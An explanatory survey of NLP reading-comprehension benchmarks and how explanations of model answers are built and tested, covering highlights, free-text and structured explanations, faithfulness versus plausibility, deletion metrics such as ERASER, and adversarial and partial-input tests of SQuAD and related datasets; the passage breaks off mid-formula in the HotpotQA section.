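# From reading comprehension to reasoning beyond the text: how benchmarks changed what an explanation must show

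## What benchmarks ask for and what explanations are

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, many benchmarks consist of questions about a text, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. This score doesn't show how the model reached its answers, so some benchmarks also include explanations. People usually write these explanations or mark them in the text, and researchers use them to train models to explain their answers or to judge the explanations that models produce. What counts as an explanation depends a good deal on the benchmark's questions.

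### Evidence inside and outside the text

*A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) presents two questions side by side. One is when Erik Watts's father was born. The answer is May 5, 1939, and the explanation is two sentences retrieved from the supplied text. One sentence identifies Erik as the son of Bill Watts, a member of a professional wrestling hall of fame. The other gives the birth date of William F. Watts Jr., a former wrestler in the same hall of fame.

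The other question calls for an example of a force producing heat, and the right answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The explanation has five parts, none of which is in the question: that a stick is an object, that rubbing things together means moving one against the other, that friction is a force, that friction arises when two surfaces move against each other, and that friction raises an object's temperature.

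The question about Watts belongs to an extractive task, in which a reader can find both the answer and the evidence for it in the supplied text. The solver mainly has to match a person to "father of Erik" and a date to "born on", using paraphrase and coreference (recognising that two expressions refer to the same thing). The question about heat belongs to an unstated-knowledge task, which needs facts or inference steps that the input does not state, such as common sense or elementary science. Thayaparan and colleagues call such tasks "abstractive" because the solver has to generalise from particular sticks to broader categories before any rule about friction applies. Some of the five facts only make that generalisation (a stick is an object), while others state the science (friction raises temperature). A complete explanation for science questions of this type takes six facts on average,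 according to the survey. Both examples are multi-hop questions, since answering either requires combining two or more facts.

The two types of task differ in degree. Neither sentence about the Watts family states that Bill is short for William, or that a man whose son is Erik is Erik's father. English speakers supply both links without noticing. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), a set of annotated explanations for questions about Wikipedia passages, contains many similar cases. One question is how many seats the University of Michigan's stadium has, and the relevant sentence reads "Its official capacity is 107,601." That sentence answers the question only for a reader who knows what "its" refers to and takes official capacity to mean the number of seats. Another passage calls a singer "the winner," and the reader must work out which season of which talent show she won. When Lamm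 and colleagues examined 100 of their examples, only 12% of the paired expressions in the question and passage matched word for word.

The five facts about friction also leave a gap, since they do not include the fact that getting warm is a rise in temperature. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) argues that everyday explanations are necessarily incomplete, because people do not set out every step from first principles. In one of its examples, an explanation of why a passage supports the claim that a certain album came out in 1997 never states that 1997 is a year. No task, then, states all the knowledge it requires, but tasks can usefully be compared by how much is missing and whether it concerns wording or the world.

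This problem soon arises in classifying real benchmarks. The survey describes HotpotQA, the source of the Watts question, as "closer to extractive". It classifies MultiRC, a set of multiple-choice questions about paragraphs, as abstractive because the questions draw on common sense, causal relations and arithmetic. Yet MultiRC's explanations are passages from the text, and much of the inference from passage to answer stays implicit.

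### Highlights, free text and structure

Much research on explanations uses natural language inference (NLI), a task that involves no questions. The model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets that contain human explanations, uses a pair with the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk." The label is "neutral", which means that the premise leaves the hypothesis open, because the man may be running or sitting down. The label would be "entailment" if the hypothesis were that a man is wearing shorts, and "contradiction" if it were that the man is wearing a winter coat.

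The known answers in NLI are the judgements of people, who sometimes disagree. Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists five judgements beside each of its sample pairs. One pair describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that she is happy and dressed as a fairy. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, and the corpus labels the pair neutral.

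Wiegreffe and Marasović sort explanations by their form. A highlight, which many papers call an extractive rationale, consists of words or sentences selected from the input. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that he is "not going to waste any more words on it". The label is negative, and the highlight is "extraordinarily horrendous". This short phrase is sufficient, meaning that it is enough on its own to give the label. A comprehensive highlight would contain all the evidence, including the refusal to waste more words. Wiegreffe and Marasović treat sufficiency as a requirement for any highlight and comprehensiveness as an extra that makes some tests possible. The two sentences about the Watts family are also a highlight, made of whole sentences.

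A free-text explanation consists of ordinary sentences and may contain information absent from the input. For the man in shorts, the explanation is that "wearing shorts does not mean he is running on the sidewalk". Highlighting could not explain this label, because the pair is neutral due to something missing from the premise, and an annotator can only highlight words that are there. Detecting personal attacks in online comments raises the same problem, since a comment without an attack has no words to highlight as evidence.

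Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI*, the dataset this pair comes from, by having annotators mark words and then write a sentence that used at least half of them. The researchers also checked that the sentence contained unmarked words, because they held that a correct explanation has to state a link between the marked ones. Tan makes the more general point that "evidence alone does not explain". Marked words show where the support is, but the reader still has to work out how it leads to the label.

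A structured explanation has a constrained form, such as a chain or tree of facts leading to the answer. The five facts about friction are one, at least in the benchmark they come from, which links them into a graph. Wiegreffe and Marasović take their own example from QED, where the question is who sang the theme song of *From Russia with Love*. The explanation has three components:

- a sentence from the passage, which credits Lionel Bart with composing the theme song and Matt Monro with singing it;
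- a statement that "the theme song from russia with love" in the question and "The theme song" in the passage are the same thing;
- a pattern of entailment: if the song was "sung by ANSWER", then ANSWER sang it.

Each component of a QED explanation can be checked separately, which is harder with a paragraph of free text. However, the format doesn't cover every example, because it requires a single sentence to imply the answer once the references are clear. Among the examples with a correct short answer, 77% met that condition. A question about where a television series was filmed did not, because the passage spreads the locations over several sentences.

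### Why the answer is right and why the model gave it

An explanation in any of these forms may address why the answer is right or why the model gave it. The facts about friction show why rubbing sticks is a good answer, even if a model picked that option at random or never attempted the item. Most explanations in benchmarks address why the answer is right, because annotators produce them for a label already taken to be correct.

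Whether facts can lead to an answer is easily confused with whether a model used them to reach it. Thayaparan and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to how the model got from the problem to its conclusion, and then count a set of relevant background facts as one way of giving that answer. They have in mind models designed to make their inference visible. But the background facts show only that the answer can be reached from the question, not that a given model reached it that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the claim that a design reveals the model's reasoning must itself be verified.

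Jacovi and Goldberg also give the standard definitions. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing as support for the answer, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a model in which one component produces the answer and a second is trained to imitate explanations written by people. The second component's explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to how the first component reached its answer. They also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is unfaithful, it may do more harm than having none.

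An explanation can also be plausible without being correct, because it can convince a reader without being a sound argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates such soundness from faithfulness. Explanations written by people can be unsound too. Tan reproduces an annotator's explanation for a pair in which bikers ride on a stone road before spectators and the hypothesis is only that they are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is neither certain nor relevant. Tan adds, from older work in psychology, that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Even a good human explanation may therefore not describe how its author reached the label.

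Plausibility and faithfulness call for different evidence. Plausibility can rest on human judgement. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), for instance, assumes that a plausible explanation should stress the words that e-SNLI's annotators marked. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as evidence of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-made correct answers, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show how the model went wrong.

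An explanation can help users without accurately showing what the model relied on. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the system, even though the highlights would misreport what the model relied on.

Lamm and colleagues propose a causal criterion, under which an explanation is faithful if changing it changes the model's output accordingly. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation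 simplifies and so loses something. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

The gap between plausible and faithful explanations matters partly because a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a science benchmark contains the question "Which of these will a magnet pick up?" with the options "a wooden spoon", "a plastic cup" and "a nail made of ordinary iron". The writer added the last four words because some nails are aluminium. If the writer took the same care throughout, the right option will often be the longest, and a model could often answer correctly by choosing the longest option.

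An artefact is a regularity left in a dataset by how people made it, which predicts the answer without the intended inference. For example, the correct option might usually be the longest. A model that picks the longest option is taking a shortcut, which means it reaches the right answer without making the intended inference. Asked to explain its answer to a question about a magnet and a nail, the same model might write that magnets attract iron and that the nail is iron. Both statements are true and most readers would accept them, but they have nothing to do with how the model chose.

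Real datasets contain artefacts too. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* notes that some families of words in the Stanford corpus appear mostly under one label. One way to look for such artefacts is a partial-input test, which gives a model only part of each item (here, the options without the question) and measures how often it still answers correctly.

Extractive tasks also allow shortcuts. If the passages about the Watts family contained only one full date, a model could return it without working out who anyone's father was. In that case, though, the researcher can check directly whether the model took the shortcut.

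### What deletion can test

Suppose a model answers "May 5, 1939" and marks the two sentences. A reader who fills in the small missing steps can see why the answer is right. The marks also imply that the model relied on those sentences, which a researcher can test by deleting them and running the model again. If it still answers "May 5, 1939", it got the date from somewhere else. The researcher can also keep the two sentences and delete the rest, to see whether the answer stays the same. If the answer stays the same when only the sentence about Erik's parentage is deleted, the model was probably matching on the date. Jacovi and Goldberg call these tests erasure, and measures of sufficiency and comprehensiveness turn the results into scores.

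Erasure has its own weaknesses. In the film review, a model may rely on "extraordinarily horrendous" and still answer "negative" after the researcher deletes the phrase, because the rest of the sentence is also negative. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the method assumes each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Even so, the highlight identifies specific text that the researcher can remove.

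The sticks question allows no comparable test, because the input doesn't include the fact that friction raises temperature, so the researcher cannot remove it. If the model wrote its explanation after its answer, deleting that fact from the explanation doesn't change the answer. The researcher could add the five facts to the input and ask again, but that makes the item nearly extractive. Success would show that the model can use the facts when they are provided, but not whether it used them before. Hiding the question may expose a model that guesses from the options, but it cannot show that a model that needs the question reasons about friction. A marked span can therefore both justify the answer and serve as a testable claim about the model when the evidence is in the text, but when the evidence is unstated, a written explanation can justify the answer and a separate test is needed to check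 whether it also describes how the model reached it.

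## 2015–2019: answers in the passage, explanations as selected words

Deleting a marked sentence is informative only if the model needed the passage to answer. The large reading-comprehension benchmarks of 2015 and 2016 were meant to ask questions that required the passage, and one team removed every name from the text for this purpose.

### Questions made from news summaries

Before 2015, collections of real documents with questions and answers held only hundreds of examples, enough to test a model but too few to train a neural network. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built a much larger collection from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. Both news websites publish a few bullet points summarising each article. The researchers turned these into over a million questions by removing one name at a time, so nobody had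 to write questions by hand. The model has to work out the missing name from the article.

One of the Daily Mail articles reports that a BBC producer allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson will not press charges, and its next sentence gives the producer's name. The question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is Oisin Tymon.

Anyone who had followed the news could answer without the article. Some questions didn't even require knowledge of the news. A program based only on which words tend to follow which in the Daily Mail would complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced each name with a code, such as "ent212" for Clarkson and "ent193" for Tymon. They changed the codes each time they presented the item to the model, so it could not learn anything about "ent212" that applied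 to other articles. They argued that a model could now answer only by using the article.

Their best models used attention, which gives each word in the passage a weight and combines the words according to those weights. One such model, the Attentive Reader, answered 63.0% of the CNN test questions correctly. The same model with equal weights scored 39.4%, and always choosing the most frequent name in the article scored 33.2%.

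The weights were also an early form of highlight. Hermann and colleagues shaded the heavily weighted words in articles and presented these heat maps as a way to see the model's inference. One shows an article about a sailor killed in a parachute accident, and the question asks for the name of the "deceased" sailor. To answer, the model has to connect "deceased" with "killed" and work out who "he" is in "he was identified". Hermann and colleagues cautioned that the model mixes information from the surrounding text into its representation of each word before it assigns any weights, so a heavy weight on "identified" may reflect other words nearby.

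In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) studied how much reading these questions required. They sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN questions into types by hand. They also trained an attention model and counted how many questions of each type it got right.

| What the question requires | Questions | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the gap | 13 | 13 |
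| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Inferring the answer from a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because of coreference errors | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard for people too | 17 | 1 |

In the easiest type, the question and the article share a phrase such as "it's clear [name] is leaning toward [name]", and the model only has to copy the second name. A typical paraphrase question asks who understands why a player won't appear at his tournament. In the article, a man says the player phoned him to say he would not be playing. Partial-clue questions come with weaker evidence. One asks for the title of a book that became a television film, and the article mentions only that the author's book is "not a religious book".

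Only two of the 100 questions required information from several sentences, whereas Hermann and colleagues had believed that most questions in the dataset did. The sample is small and comes only from CNN, but other results support the finding. A conventional classifier with eight types of hand-designed feature reached 67.9% accuracy on the CNN test set, higher than every neural network Hermann and colleagues had tried. Its most useful feature was whether the words next to the gap also appeared next to a candidate name in the article.

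A careful person could not confidently answer a quarter of the questions in the sample. This was partly because the method for hiding names relied on a program to decide which expressions referred to the same person, and the program made mistakes. Chen and colleagues' best single model scored 73.6% on CNN, which they concluded was already close to the highest achievable score. For most of the answerable questions, highlighting a single sentence would have covered all the evidence needed.

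### Questions written for Wikipedia paragraphs

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid people to write questions instead. They randomly picked 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by PageRank, a measure based on links between pages, and extracted 23,215 paragraphs from them. Crowdworkers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. The instructions asked them to use their own words, and the website stopped them from copying and pasting. Other workers then answered the development and test questions, which gave each question at least three answers and provided an estimate of human performance.

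SQuAD contains 107,785 questions, each answered by a continuous stretch of text from a paragraph. One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensation "that falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find those words and realise that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location.

Rajpurkar and colleagues examined how the wording of 192 questions differed from the passage. The grammar differed in 64.1% of the questions and 33.3% used synonyms, with some questions in both groups. Answering 13.6% of the questions required more than one sentence of the passage, a far larger share than Chen and colleagues had found for CNN, though this category includes questions where the reader only has to resolve a pronoun.

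Even in a benchmark designed around answers in the passage, 9.1% of questions required world knowledge that the passage left out. For example, to answer which governing bodies have veto power, a reader must know that the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union are governing bodies, because the passage says only that they have that power.

SQuAD highlights the answer to each question but not the words that explain it. "Gravity" is marked, but the words that support it, "precipitation" and "falls under", are not. The obvious evidence is the sentence around the answer, and finding it was the easier part of the task. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its F1 score for the exact answer, which measures how far the words of two answers overlap, was only 51.0%, against 86.8% for people. Neural models soon closed much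 of this gap, although adversarial tests from 2017 onwards raised doubts about what they had learned.

### A model that selects its own evidence

An attention heat map does not show whether the model needed the shaded words, because attention gives every word some weight. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) designed a model that must predict from only a few words it selects. They tested it on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where drinkers write a paragraph about a beer and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. To predict five stars for appearance, the model should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

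The model consists of two neural networks, a generator and an encoder, and it works in four steps:

1. The generator reads the whole review and assigns each word a probability of selection.
2. The program uses these probabilities to draw a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for each word.
3. The encoder receives only the words marked 1 and predicts the rating.
4. The program computes a cost, which rises with the error in the rating, the number of words kept and the number of breaks between them.

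Written out, the cost is

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ is the true rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z$ is the string of ones and zeros. The first term is the squared error of the encoder's prediction. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where the string switches between 0 and 1. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the penalty for each selected word and each switch.

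The third term leads the model to select phrases. Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 0.0003 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.0006, which is within the range Lei and colleagues used. Selecting five consecutive words in the middle of a review adds 0.0015 to the loss for their number and 0.0012 for two switches, or 0.0027 in total. Five scattered words add the same amount for their number but involve ten switches, which brings the total to 0.0075. For comparison, a prediction that is wrong by a quarter of a star adds 0.0025. The scattered words would have to improve the prediction noticeably to offset their larger penalty.

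The model trains only on reviews and ratings, without labels showing which words to select. Training aims to lower the average loss over all the selections the generator might make. A review of average length (145 words) has $2^{145}$ possible selections, too many to compute that average exactly in practice, so Lei and colleagues sample a few selections for each review.

The encoder learns from these samples in the usual way, by small adjustments that reduce the error. The generator is harder to train, because a word is either in or out. As Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, explain, the signal that normally tells a network how to adjust itself cannot pass through such a choice. Lei and colleagues use a method in the style of REINFORCE, an older algorithm for learning from trial and error:

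$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}{\partial \theta_g} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g}\right]$$

The symbol $\theta_g$ is the generator's parameters, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator makes selection $z$ for review $x$. For each sampled selection, the program computes the parameter change that would make that selection more likely, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to the cost. Over many samples, high-cost selections become rarer and low-cost ones more common.

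Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described. They measured precision, the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. They compared their method with an attention model and with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler type of classifier that here used single words and pairs of adjacent words (bigrams).

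| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator and encoder | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Lei and colleagues' main result, an extraction accuracy of 96% against 38% for the SVM and 81% for attention, is for appearance only. The generator selected about 14% of the words for that aspect and 7% for the other two. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the model and got a similar 94.8% for appearance. Their own version, which allows selection values between 0 and 1 and so doesn't need REINFORCE, reached 98.1%.

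These figures show that the model found the right part of the review, but not that it chose the right words there, since any word in a sentence about appearance counts as correct, even "the". The task is also fairly easy because, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out, each aspect often has its own sentence with a clear opinion in it.

Drinkers who like a beer's smell tend to like its appearance too, so a model could predict one rating from words about the other. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets in which the ratings were less closely related, with 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses the original reviews because it studies such misleading correlations. According to its instructions, other researchers should ask the dataset's original authors for permission. Stanford withdrew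 its public copy of the roughly 1.5 million reviews at BeerAdvocate's request, according to the university's *Web data* page.

In a second experiment, which didn't depend on marked sentences, Lei and colleagues used the selected words to search for similar questions on Ask Ubuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. With about 12% of the text, the search scored 54.6 on a standard measure of ranking quality, slightly better than the 53.0 it scored with the full body of each question. The selections kept the information useful for the search and dropped some of the noise.

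### When a selection becomes a code

In Lei and colleagues' design, the encoder receives only the words that the generator selects. Those words still may not be the reason for the prediction, because the generator processes the whole review and can signal its own prediction through the words it selects.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a hypothetical case with two labels, in which the generator selects the first word of the text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The encoder can learn to predict the label perfectly from the position of the selected word. The selection is sufficient and as short as possible, but it explains nothing. In a less extreme example from the beer reviews, a drinker complains that a cloudy beer "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water" and has "no head, no lacing". A model like Lei and colleagues' selected "really cloudy lots",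 "yellow", "no" and "no", but left out "gross".

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words the generator left out. The generator is trained so that the encoder predicts the label well and the third network predicts it badly. Its selection must therefore be comprehensive as well as sufficient. Sufficiency alone had allowed a code based on first and last words, but that code leaves all the real evidence in the remaining text, where the third network can use it. For the swamp-water review, the full version of this model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

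### Scoring a highlight by deletion

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to produce highlights but had tested them on different data with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven existing datasets into one format and included human-marked highlights for each. The lengths below are averages in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Dataset | Task | Length |
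|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a paragraph is correct | 303 |
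| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that calls for common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Label a pair of sentences for natural language inference | 16 |

CoS-E and e-SNLI also contain free-text explanations, which ERASER leaves out.

DeYoung and colleagues score highlights in two ways. One is agreement with the words that people marked, which concerns plausibility. The other is meant to capture faithfulness, and it turns the deletion tests into two formulas:

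$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_i)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x_i)_j - m(r_i)_j$$

In both formulas, $x_i$ is the input, $r_i$ is the highlight and $j$ is the label the model predicted from the full input. The term $m(x_i)_j$ is the probability the model gave that label, and $x_i \setminus r_i$ is the input without the highlight. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it should make the model less confident. Its sufficiency score should be low, because that score measures how much confidence the model loses when it has only the highlight.

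In a hypothetical example, a model classifies the review "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat and the music is lovely" as negative with a probability of 0.90.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the jokes fall flat" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
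| "and the" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The phrase about the jokes is nearly enough to give the label, but its comprehensiveness is modest because deleting it leaves the complaint about the plot. Marking both complaints raises comprehensiveness to 0.75. Sufficiency falls just below zero because the model is more confident without the praise for the music. The words "And the" score badly on both measures.

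Many methods score every word instead of selecting some. To evaluate these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They compared attention weights with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. Attention agreed with people's highlights better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On FEVER, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.034 for random words and 0.212 for the words LIME scored highest.

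This result counts against using heat maps as evidence of a model's reasoning, though DeYoung and colleagues tested newer models than the Attentive Reader. The formulas also have a weakness. Removing words may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and some of the model's lost confidence may come from that. DeYoung and colleagues describe the measures as a starting point and consider how to measure faithfulness an open problem.

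ERASER also showed how heavily Lei and colleagues' method had depended on the beer reviews. DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt the model and, as in the original, trained it without human highlights. On five of the seven datasets, the overlap between its selections and people's highlights rounded to 0.000. Its predictions were hardly worse. On FEVER it scored 0.718, while a version trained on people's highlights scored 0.719. DeYoung and colleagues still treat such models as faithful by construction, because the second network receives only the selected words, but the first-word, last-word code is a good reason to doubt this.

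### When there is nothing to select

Every method so far assumes that the evidence is a subset of the input. Lei and colleagues' string of ones and zeros can only keep or drop input words, and ERASER's formulas can only delete them.

This assumption fails for labels that rest on an absence, such as "no attack" on an online comment. Suppose a model correctly gives that label to "Thanks for fixing the date in the second paragraph." If "Thanks" or any other part is deleted, the rest is still harmless and the model's confidence should stay high. Comprehensiveness is therefore close to zero for every possible highlight, even one covering the whole comment, since an empty comment contains no attack either. Sufficiency is also close to zero, which normally indicates a good highlight, but here "the date in" scores as well as any other phrase.

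For a comment that contains no attack, Lei and colleagues' training objective would favour selecting no words. An empty selection incurs no penalty for words or breaks, and the encoder can learn to treat it as a sign of no attack. The prediction would be right, but the empty selection would not show a moderator whether the model had considered a sarcastic phrase.

When a text reports an absence, annotators can mark the sentence that reports it, such as a statement in an Evidence Inference article that a treatment made no significant difference. FEVER's original version, however, also has the label "not enough information" for claims that the sources neither support nor refute, and DeYoung and colleagues left those claims out. They kept the neutral pairs in e-SNLI, but annotators of those pairs could mark words only in the hypothesis. For the man in white shorts, they could mark "running"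 but not the premise's lack of evidence that he is running.

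## 2017–2019: models that pass without the intended inference

By mid-2017 the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7%, close to the human score of 91.2%. The score doesn't show whether a system reads the passage or just looks for a phrase of the right type near words from the question, because both methods give the same answer on most SQuAD questions. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) changed the passages so that the two methods would give different answers.

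### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

One SQuAD paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. BiDAF, a leading model of the time, correctly answered the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph. The right answer was still Elway, since the new sentence is about a different man, number and event, but the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

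A procedure called AddSent produces these sentences in four steps:

1. A program alters the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program takes a fake answer of the same type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
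3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that conflicts with the right answer. The program tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that does the most damage.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang looked more closely at four of them and found that when a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. AddAny, a more aggressive program, searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that make the model answer wrongly. It lowered the four models' average F1 score from 75.7% to 6.7%.

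People's scores also fell with AddSent, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Most of that drop occurs because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, which gives people up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake. When Jia and Liang added a single randomly chosen sentence instead, people scored 89.2%.

The pattern of errors is consistent with word matching. Of the questions that the stronger version of BiDAF continued to answer correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it began to get wrong.

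Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on passages with distracting sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

The sentence about Elway would convince a reader as an explanation, but a model that merely matched "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" would highlight the same sentence as a model that understood it. Testing on the altered passage is the only way to tell the two models apart.

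### Leaving out the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, used partial-input tests. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage and its answer with a randomly chosen question. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage. If the model had to pick its answer from the text, they scattered the possible answers among random words in the replacement. They then trained existing models on the altered data.

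The weakest benchmark was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks made of computer-generated stories and questions with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 tasks. On task 2, the passage-only model scored 86%, compared with 100% for the model given the full input. On task 3, the passage-only model scored higher than the full-input model, 60% to 39%. On task 18, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full-input model.

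The other benchmarks varied widely. The scores below are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where they are F1.

| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

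The Children's Book Test gives a model 20 sentences from a story and asks for a word missing from the next one. Who-did-What asks for a person's name removed from the first sentence of a news article, and supplies another article about the same events. The dataset keeps real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about particular people. This supports Hermann and colleagues' decision to replace names with codes in the CNN questions, where partial input helped much less.

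Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed", yet Jia and Liang had misled all sixteen models they tested on it a year earlier. These results are compatible because matching words between a question and a passage requires both, so removing either one prevents this shortcut as well as the intended reading. The low scores with only one input show that models needed both on SQuAD, but not how they combined them.

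Kaushik and Lipton wanted every new reading-comprehension dataset to come with models' scores on incomplete input. Some later designers tried to prevent the problem when the questions were written. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers examples of bad questions, including ones answerable without the passage.

### Two-step questions answered in one step

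Splitting the evidence between two paragraphs was another way to discourage word matching. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and asked them to write questions that required both. In most pairs, the first article linked to the second. The rest described two similar things, such as two rock bands, for workers to compare. The workers also marked the sentences needed for the answer, called supporting facts. The dataset has 112,779 questions.

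One question asks which band a member of Mother Love Bone, who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, had belonged to earlier. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on another album names Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun. The supporting facts are five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs.

Yang and colleagues scored models on the answer, on the supporting facts and on both together. The joint score multiplies the precision $P$ of the two parts and does the same for the recall $R$:

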